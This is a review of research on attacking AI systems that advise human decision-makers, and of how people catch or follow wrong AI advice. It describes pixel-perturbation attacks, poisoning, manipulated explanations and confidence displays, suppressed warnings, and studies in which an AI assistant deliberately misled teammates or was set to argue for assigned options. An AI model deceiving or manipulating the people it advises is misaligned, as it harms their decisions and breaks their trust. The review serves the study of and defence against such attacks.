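# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of AI systems that advise human decision-makers

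## What does it mean to attack an AI system that only gives advice?

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output a person, the decision-maker, may accept, change or reject before making the final decision. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is an AI adviser if a radiologist writes the diagnosis, and so is a chatbot that a health worker consults before telling a family what dose to give. Adversarial robustness is the ability of a system to keep working when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Corrupted advice causes harm through the decisions people make after receiving it, so the relevant system is the joint system made up of the adviser, the decision-maker and the interface between them.

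The evidence comes from three kinds of study. Some experiments show people AI advice that contains unplanned errors. In others, a researcher plays the attacker and corrupts the advice participants receive. Simulations replace the participants with equations or programs. Results from one kind do not always apply to another, because an attacker can pick the errors people are least likely to catch, and a simulated person follows whatever rules the programmer wrote.

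### Adversarial attacks and the usual test

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an AI system's inputs, training, outputs or explanations, made to cause a harmful result. The classic case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed its pixels by amounts too small to see, and an image-recognition network then classified it as a gibbon, a result that the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints. They computed the change in one step:

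η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J a measure of the network's error. The formula raises or lowers each pixel's value by ε, whichever would increase the error. Each change is tiny, but their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the output by εmn, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels while each change stays invisible.

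Newer models that describe pictures in words have the same weakness. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered a photograph of a military tank so that a model described it as an ambulance, though the picture looked the same to a person. They used the usual robustness test, perturbing 1,000 images, asking four small open models to describe each in one sentence, and having another language model judge whether the description had changed. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that make the model give the output the attacker wants. At the smallest perturbation, it was between 93% and 99.8% if any wrong description counted, and between 2% and 41% if the model had to describe a particular other image chosen beforehand.

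That gap comes from the definition of success, since the models and the perturbation size were the same. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates support a comparison only when they estimate comparable quantities. This requires a threat model that states what counts as success, which cases the attacker targets, and under what conditions. They write mainly about prompts that get chatbots to comply with harmful requests, but the point also holds for images. From here on, a threat model means a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks in much the same way. For example, it classifies attackers by knowledge, from "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the model,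 to "black-box" attackers, who can at most send it queries.

The attacker's goal is the part of an attack that changes most when the AI only advises. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that the standard research setting counts an attack as successful when the model mislabels something, and warns that this setting may miss something important wherever the attacker has an easier route to the goal. An attacker has several such routes when the target is an AI adviser.

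### From the case to the decision

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, write the process of AI-assisted decision-making as a chain:

x → AI model → (ŷ, e) → H → y_h

The model takes a case x, such as a scan, and produces an answer ŷ and an explanation e. The human H reads both and makes the final decision y_h, but the usual test covers only ŷ.

An attacker can alter the input, as with the panda and the tank. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion. The attacker can also insert or modify training data before anyone asks for advice, which they call poisoning, or corrupt the output itself. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), the assistant was hostile from the start. It joined teams of three people in a trivia game and tried to make the group's answers worse.

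An attacker can target an AI system's explanation separately from its prediction. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) describes attacks that alter a classifier's explanation without altering its prediction, including ones that hide the traces an adversarial image would otherwise leave in the explanation. Language models can be attacked in more ways. Fan and colleagues list manipulated prompts, malicious fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), poisoned data, and software that rewrites the model's text before it reaches the screen. In one of their scenarios, such software changes the explanation given by a financial assistant on a web page without changing the model's calculations.

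Whoever controls the screen can also alter the interface around the answer, such as its highlighting or the confidence figure beside it. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) mentions earlier work that adjusted the displayed confidence so that people would trust the AI as much as it deserved. An attacker could adjust it to make people trust the AI too much or too little.

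The last point of entry is people's memory of how the adviser did before, which the chain leaves out because it shows a single case. An attacker can leave the early cases alone so that the AI builds a good record, then exploit that record later. The assistant in *Learning to Lie* learned a model of how its teammates' trust changed and used it to do harm. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) simulate an attacker who chooses when to strike.

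### Trust, reliance and four outcomes

Trust is a person's belief that the AI adviser is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is what the person does with the advice. People may rely on a system they don't trust, as when a nurse with no time to check follows a system she doubts. Fan and colleagues report that more than 200 participants gave nearly the same trust ratings to wrong answers with persuasive explanations as to right answers with honest ones. These ratings measure what participants believed, so any effect on their decisions has to be inferred.

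Psychologists studied reliance on advice before AI systems gave any, using experiments in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Experiments with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The simplest measure of reliance is the share of recommendations that people follow, but on its own it is a poor guide to how good their decisions are. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right two times out of three and a person follows it two times out of three. If the person rejects only the wrong recommendation, all three decisions can be right. If the person rejects a right one and follows the wrong one, only one decision is right.

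What matters, then, is which advice people follow. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) names automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation in place of one's own checking, among the causes of over-reliance. A stricter scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out, also takes account of what the person thought before seeing the advice:

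| Person's first decision | AI's advice | What the person then does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first decision | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

Cases where the person and the AI are both right are excluded, because nobody can tell from them whether the person followed the advice or would have decided the same way alone. For ordinary errors, the rates can be low. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. People missed 3.9% of the chances to let the AI correct them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. The second rate rose above 10% when two AI models agreed on the same wrong answer. The study involved no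 attacker, but an attacker able to corrupt both models would presumably try to make them agree on a wrong answer.

The scheme misses some of the errors an attack can cause. An attack-induced decision error is a final decision that is wrong because of the attack and would otherwise have been right. Suppose a doctor would misread a scan on her own but would accept the AI's correct reading. If an attacker changes the AI's reading to match her mistake, she keeps her wrong answer. None of the table's rows covers this case, even though the patient would have been diagnosed correctly without the attack. To find such errors, evaluators have to compare decisions made with attacked advice against decisions made with clean advice.

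The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) points out that a health worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers, whereas one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This difference depends on the fallback being decent. If the AI is far better than the person, or there is no time for a second look, driving people away from good advice can do as much harm as giving them bad advice.

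### What the attacker may want

The most obvious aim is to make people follow wrong advice. An attacker can start by changing the input so that the AI errs, or can leave the AI's existing errors in place and make them convincing. Fan and colleagues study the second kind of attack. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, had already shown in a study with domain experts that misleading explanations can raise trust in a flawed model.

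An attacker may instead want people to abandon good advice. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023), participants identified birds with the help of a classifier that was right 96% of the time, and the attacker altered some of the images to make it err. The attacker wanted participants to notice these errors. Trust and reliance fell most when the errors were on birds that participants felt sure about.

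The third aim is to steer decisions without changing the AI's answer. Li and Yin gave every participant in a task the same AI predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and varied only the explanations. Each explanation showed how much each fact about the defendant had counted for or against the prediction. They trained a model of how people respond to such explanations, then searched for ones that would push people towards predicting reoffending for Black defendants and no reoffending for white ones, while still appearing to support the AI's prediction. Across the study's tasks, these manipulated explanations made decisions significantly less fair between groups, and people generally noticed nothing odd. Because the AI's predictions didn't change, the attack success rate on a standard robustness test would have been zero.

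### How the person changes the result

Fan and colleagues (2025) illustrate the possible outcomes of an attack with a hypothetical self-driving car whose software misreads an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack fails if the driver sees the stop sign, or feels the car accelerate where it should slow down, and brakes. It succeeds if the driver is not paying attention. A driver who catches the error may also stop trusting the car and start overriding it when it is right, so the attack can cause harm in situations the attacker did not tamper with.

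A person can block an attack only if they have something to check the advice against. Anyone who looks at the altered photograph of the tank sees a tank. An analyst who sorts thousands of machine-written descriptions and opens few of the pictures has no such check on the rest, even though the model, the attack and its success rate against the model are the same in both cases.

Fan and colleagues conclude that an attack which fools the model is "only halfway successful", and that an analysis which ignores human safeguards will overstate the damage. The first claim holds for attacks that work through wrong answers. The second is too one-sided, because ignoring the person can also understate the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack changes the AI's answer in 90 of 100 cases and the person catches 60 of them. Thirty wrong decisions remain, a third of what one would expect from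 the attack's success rate. But if those 60 visible errors lead the person to reject right advice in 70 later cases and decide them wrongly, the total is 100 wrong decisions, compared with 90 if the person had accepted every answer and kept trusting the system. Li and Yin's result also supports this objection, since their attack works only because a person reads the explanation.

### How much research includes the person

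Fan and colleagues found that only 9 of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, about one in a thousand, dealt meaningfully with human factors. They started from a list of arXiv papers maintained by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and kept the 5,719 whose title or abstract contained a word such as "human", "trust" or "confidence". They then used software to score how similar each abstract was in meaning to descriptions of six human-related topics, with a cut-off of 0.4, and checked the results manually to arrive at the nine. Four concerned trust in AI systems, three concerned ethical and social implications, and two concerned human perception of the altered inputs. None fell under effects on decision-making or "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person takes part.

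The keyword filter let through more than 60% of the list, but it could still drop a paper that refers to people only as radiologists or drivers. The similarity score is more likely to have excluded relevant papers, because an abstract with five sentences on an algorithm and one on a test with users will resemble a description of algorithms. It may have excluded *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, a 2023 arXiv paper with the missing category in its title. That paper may also have been absent from the list, failed the manual check or been placed under another heading. The decision-making column is empty for 2023, even though the bird experiment dates from that year and measured reliance directly. The experiment appeared at a conference, so a list drawn from arXiv might not include it.

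The total also depends on how the field is defined. Vassilev and colleagues, who include attacks on privacy and training data, report more than 11,354 arXiv references between 2021 and July 2024. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that Carlini's list stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries across all years, and announces a continuation that uses a classifier to select papers. Many of the papers in any such total concern systems that don't advise anyone, so a low share is partly to be expected. But even if the filters had missed nine relevant papers for every one they found, the share would be only about 1%. The neglect is probably real, although the figure of nine is uncertain.

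## Does testing the model alone predict how people will do with it?

Testing the model alone only roughly predicts how people will do with it, even when nobody is attacking. Several experiments have tested models and their users on the same tasks, with advice that contained only ordinary errors.

### The same questions with and without a person

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, took 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers widely use to score language models, and had people answer them with a chatbot. The questions covered physics, moral judgement and three levels of mathematics. Each of the 650 paid participants answered three questions alone and nine with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and earned ten cents for every right answer. On the chatbot questions, about half went straight to the chatbot, while the others first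 tried each question themselves. The researchers also tested each model alone, asking it every question 50 times.

The table gives the percentage of right answers. The joint results are for people who went straight to the chatbot.

| Subject | People alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
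| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

In maths and physics, people scored higher with GPT-4o than without it, but GPT-4o alone scored higher still. In maths, people using Llama did about as well as Llama alone. On the moral questions, Llama alone was right only 49% of the time, but people using it scored 72%. That was lower than the 79% people scored unaided, though the drop could be due to chance.

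The gap between the two models was also far smaller for users than a buyer would expect from the benchmark scores. Averaged over the subjects, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone, by 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 when people first tried the question themselves.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether users did well on the same questions as the model. Across questions, the correlation between users' accuracy and the model's was about 0.45. If users had been exactly as accurate as the model on each question, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, falling short of 1 only because of chance. Using people's unaided accuracy as well as the model's to predict users' accuracy raised the correlation to 0.63 at most.

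Part of the mismatch comes from how researchers test models. For the scores in the table, the models answered in their own words. Many leaderboards instead require a single-letter answer. Tested that way, GPT-4o's score in high-school maths falls from 85% to about 50%, well below the 70% its users reached. Across all subjects and both models, single-letter scores differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 points, compared with 10 points for free answers.

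The test format also affects newer models' scores. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five of them judged how urgently a patient needed care. They were right 63.6% of the time in an exam format with fixed options, and 70.1% when the same cases were written as ordinary patient messages. No patients took part, so both scores are for the models alone.

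### How the answers go wrong

Only 34% of the conversations in ChatBench followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, in which the person asks nearly the original question, the model answers, and the person submits that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model always answered correctly on its own but that a user got wrong with its help. They found more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. In 64% of them, GPT-4o never gave the right answer, usually because its reply contained no clear answer. People had often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number that a maths problem needed. In the other 36%, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the person chose another one.

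These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o itself classified the conversations. The researchers also disabled copying, reasoning that people with a real question usually have it in their heads. But someone who can paste in a test result or an error message will leave out less.

Conversation also corrected errors. Among people who first answered alone, the chatbot's help turned 54% of wrong answers into right ones and 10% of right answers into wrong ones. Some users succeeded on questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of those successful conversations, the model gave the right answer, presumably because of how the users asked.

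Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the medical trial *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, showed each of 600 laypeople in Germany one of 27 real cases, described by patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then read advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not weaken the advice by asking poor questions. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's did not improve it (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

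From the scores of language models tested alone, one would have expected them to improve laypeople's accuracy modestly. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, found accuracies of 58% to 76% for language models and 47% to 62% for laypeople.

On average, people did about as well after reading ChatGPT's advice as before, but they recognised more of the emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%) and fewer of the cases suited to self-care (8.1%, down from 16.3%). There were too few emergencies to rule out chance for the first change. Interviews with 24 other people, who used the tools themselves, suggest why advice made some of them more cautious. One had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. Others decided to see a doctor quickly because the answer contained too much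 information or contradicted what they believed.

It is harder to establish whether participants could tell good advice from bad. After reading ChatGPT's advice, 83% kept their first choice. Kopka and colleagues report that people resisted most of the wrong advice from both tools, but their counts are inconsistent. They list 170 people who were wrong at first and then got right advice from Ada, but only about 141 of the 301 people in the Ada group were wrong at first.

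People still struggle to prompt newer models well. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 people through a 24-hour hacking contest with an AI assistant. They analyzed 2,299 chat messages and concluded that weak prompts and missing technical context limited participants more than the models' reasoning did. Novices often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer. The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points on the same challenges, enough for second place. Comparing the agents with the participants doesn't isolate the effect of the person, because the agents ran in purpose-built software whose design strongly affected their scores.

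### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large effect. They scored 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

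The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI scored by itself. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. The AI's accuracy and the interface were the same in both tasks, so neither could have predicted whether adding a person would improve on the AI alone. The reason for the difference is still uncertain, because the tasks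 may differ in more than one way.

People can do much better with a model than alone. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Students with the model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. This comparison doesn't show whether the students with the model did better or worse than the model would have done alone.

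A model that fails almost every task alone can still be useful to a person. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses programming tasks designed to require both a person and an AI. The researchers kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its variants and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. Models alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, 45 programmers alone passed 18.89%, and the same programmers with AI passed 31.11%. Because the researchers selected tasks that models usually fail, the results show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

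The averages in the meta-analysis are a poor guide to any particular joint system, because nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. The experiments also gave people little opportunity to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, the combination scored 0.12 higher with this feedback and 0.17 lower without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Still, a single session without feedback may understate what experienced users can do.

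### How a flawed adviser can improve safety

A low score can also make a useful adviser look dangerous. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) responds to a laboratory-safety benchmark whose creators judged current language models unsafe because the models did not exceed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a laboratory would use such a model alongside a researcher, who also overlooks hazards, especially when tired. A hazard then goes unnoticed only if both miss it, so an imperfect model can make the laboratory safer if its errors differ from the researcher's.

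Take a person and an AI who each miss 10% of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the person misses 100. If the AI's errors are independent of the person's, it catches 90 of those 100, and the two jointly miss 10, or 1% of the total. If both miss exactly the same faults, the AI catches none of the 100, and the joint miss rate stays at 10%. The AI's own accuracy is 90% either way. When the errors partly overlap, the joint rate is

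P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.1, a correlation of just 0.2 gives 2.8%, nearly three times the rate for independent errors.

Radpour's projections assume that the person and the AI miss hazards independently, so a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 70% would together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The projections also assume that the person acts on every correct warning. If the person in the earlier example dismissed half of the AI's 90 useful warnings, 55 faults would get through instead of 10. The projections leave out false alarms because Radpour regards them as a nuisance compared with a missed hazard. That is reasonable where a missed hazard could cause an explosion, but frequent false alarms may lead people to ignore real warnings.

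On these assumptions, a person and an AI together would always detect hazards at least as well as the better of the two alone. In the meta-analysis, pairs often did worse than that, although it counts all kinds of error and not only missed hazards. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so their errors were probably not independent of the AI's. Radpour recognises the problem and describes uncritical deference to wrong advice as the most dangerous case. The argument is more convincing when the person checks first and the AI then looks for anything they missed.

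### What this means for robustness tests

None of these studies involved an attacker, so they cannot show how many attacks people would catch. Llama's users largely withstood its bad moral advice, but nobody had designed that advice to fool them. The studies do give less reason to predict users' decisions from a model's score. If such predictions are off by 10 points or more when nobody has tampered with the advice, there is little reason to trust them when an attacker has.

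The example of the two checkers also shows how an attacker could exploit shared errors. Suppose the errors start out independent and the attacker can suppress 90 of the AI's 900 correct warnings. Suppressing 90 at random would raise the joint miss rate from 1% to about 1.9%, because the person would catch most of those faults anyway. Suppressing the 90 warnings about faults the person misses would raise it to 10%. The AI's own miss rate rises from 10% to 19% either way, so the two attacks would look the same in a test of the model alone. The second attack requires knowing what the person tends to overlook, and these studies offer no evidence on how easily an attacker could find that out.

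*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) calls on developers to report how well people do with a model alongside the model's own scores. It outlines a software test that compares people alone, AI alone and two ways of working together. A robustness test could run the same comparison with both clean and attacked advice. Because recruiting people is expensive, Chang and colleagues also trained simulated users on their conversations. Testing the model alone would still be a sensible first step for attacks on its answers, since it costs far less and shows whether the attack changes the advice at all.

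## When do people follow wrong AI advice, and when do they catch it?

Corrupted advice does damage mainly when people fail to notice that it is wrong. Researchers have studied what people notice mostly by planting errors. They decide beforehand which recommendations will be wrong, then compare people's decisions on those cases with their decisions on good advice. A planted error lies between an ordinary AI mistake and a deliberate attack, because the researcher chooses it deliberately but usually doesn't design it to exploit people's weaknesses.

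People in these experiments often follow wrong advice, in some experiments most of the time. They resist it best when they know the subject well and have contrary evidence in front of them. General training about AI and payment for right answers have helped less than one might hope.

### Errors of commission and omission

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was usually, but not always, right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students with only the gauges.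 When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines two standard terms for errors that clinicians make when they rely on AI. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. To cause a commission error, an attacker has to get a false statement past a reader who may notice something wrong with it. An omission error only requires the attacker to suppress a warning, which leaves nothing on the screen to arouse suspicion.

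Recent experiments with AI advisers mostly concern commission errors, but there is some evidence on omission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten of these ratings were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

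Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test on 20 radiology residents, using written reports of 15 invented cases instead of images. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable "AI estimated malignancy risk" and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw one version at random. The table gives the percentage of correct BI-RADS ratings in both experiments.

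| Experiment | Readers | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 11 inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 11 moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 5 very experienced | 82 | 46 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 early-stage residents | 57 | 39 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 advanced residents | 88 | 85 |

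Experience helped in both experiments, but by very different amounts. Wrong advice reduced the most experienced radiologists' accuracy by nearly half, while the accuracy of the advanced residents, who were still in training, barely fell. The materials probably explain much of this difference. The residents read descriptions in which someone had already put the findings into words, so the evidence against the AI was easy to see. The misleading estimates were also far from the suitable ones, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The two studies also scored answers differently, since Dusunceli Atman and colleagues accepted any rating in the right broad group.

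Wrong advice reduced the early-stage residents' accuracy even more when they chose what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy. They chose correctly 77.3% of the time with right advice and 45.3% with wrong advice. For cancers that the AI presented as low-risk, the figure fell from 92% (23 of 25 decisions) to 48% (12 of 25). Many of them followed the wrong advice even though they had some doubts about it. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 3 in the wrong estimates and 4 in the right ones.

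General training about AI offers limited protection against wrong advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases with advice from a language model to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half the physicians received advice without errors, and the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since the second group received wrong advice in only half its cases, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

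Neither the trial nor the experiment with residents had a group that worked without AI, so part of each drop may come from losing useful help. Their comparison is the right one for measuring an attack, but it does not show whether people given wrong advice would do better with no adviser. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did compare wrong advice with no advice. Wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved unaided.

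### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Members of the public show the same pattern on reasoning questions. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose most tempting answer is wrong. Many of them could choose to consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

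In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. Those with access to it scored about 25 percentage points higher than those without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice about four times in five. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot, and those who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability were less likely to.

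Wrong advice can also make people answer when they would otherwise have admitted ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, released in July 2026 and summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. Participants were asked difficult questions, could always answer "I don't know", and were given deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When they saw a suggestion, they said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy dropped to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled.

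The usual categories of over-reliance and under-reliance apply only to people who start with a right or wrong answer, so they leave out people who start with no answer and accept a wrong one from the AI. The harm in these cases can be serious, because a nurse who admits to not knowing a dose will probably ask someone, but has no reason to ask after accepting a wrong figure.

### What randomizing the direction of advice reveals

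People who agree with an adviser might have reached the same conclusion without the advice. The experiment in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) therefore randomized what the AI would recommend. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to work out whether an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative was effective and whether to expand it.

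The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a random draw determined which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agents were told to argue for the assigned option without misrepresenting the data, and to back down if the evidence contradicted it.

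The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Had they ignored the agent, they would have matched it about 50% of the time, however popular one of the options was, because the draw would have assigned the popular option to only half of the agents. This makes it possible to calculate the size of the effect. Call the two options A and B, and let m be the share of choices that match the agent. If each option is equally likely to be assigned, then

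P(choose A | agent favours A) − P(choose A | agent favours B) = 2m − 1

With m = 0.86, the result is 0.72. On average, the agent's support raised the share of analysts choosing an option by 72 percentage points. If the agent had always favoured the option that most analysts already preferred, the same 86% agreement could have occurred without any influence. Agreement is an unreliable measure of influence in medicine for the same reason. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) developed measures of an AI's influence that go beyond how often clinicians agree with it.

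Among analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own, 60% switched when it disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. Few seemed aware of how much they had taken from the agent. Mediafax reports that 77% reused its arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, while 15% credited the AI. In a survey afterwards, 52% regarded the final recommendation as more their own judgement than the agent's. Simply asking analysts whether the AI had swayed them would have badly underestimated its effect.

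The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid reports that the effect on the recommendation as a whole was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach than in a two-sided test. By that stage the analysts could compare numerical results with a threshold instead of relying only on the agent's opinion. The agent may still have affected those results by influencing the earlier choices of method.

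Whoever chooses which option the agent supports with good arguments can largely decide which methods the analysts use, even if the agent never makes a false statement. The individual analysts may still have done nothing wrong. As TecnoAndroid points out, accepting a sound argument for a reasonable method does not mean giving up one's independence.

It is less certain that the effect would be as large in ordinary work. According to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases*, Anthropic acknowledges that the study used only one task and that the researchers had deliberately set the agents to support a particular option. People may also be harder to persuade when their own money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed with an adviser how much to donate to a charity. They preferred the AI adviser to the human one,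 but neither adviser changed what they did when real money was involved. Someone deciding how much to donate may have a firmer view than someone choosing between two statistical methods.

### What makes people more or less likely to follow

Expertise seems to help when the case contains evidence that the advice is wrong, such as a suspicious feature in a report that the AI calls low-risk. The farm analysts were also experts, but none of their options was an error they could have recognized from what they knew. Liu and colleagues report that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong medical advice more often than others.

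They also report that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. This would help explain why people are so vulnerable to wrong advice on difficult questions, since those who most need help are also the least able to check it. But people also follow wrong advice that is easy to check. The students in the flight simulation could have caught every wrong recommendation by looking at a gauge, and they still followed most of them.

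Time pressure makes advice harder to check, and van Zyl cites reviews that find automation bias more common when people have to decide quickly. But in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, wrong answers from a chatbot lowered people's scores with or without a time limit. In their third, they paid people for each right answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. People did better overall, but the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered their scores. Marcoccia and colleagues likewise found that rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

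People are probably also more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, because someone who has checked fifty good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one. The direct evidence for this is less clear. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people caught far fewer failures of an automated monitor when its reliability stayed constant than when it rose and fell, but that result is more about how steady the reliability was than how high it was. In the mammography experiment, the ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged radiologists to rely on the later ones, but their effect can't be measured because every participant saw them.

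### When people reject good advice

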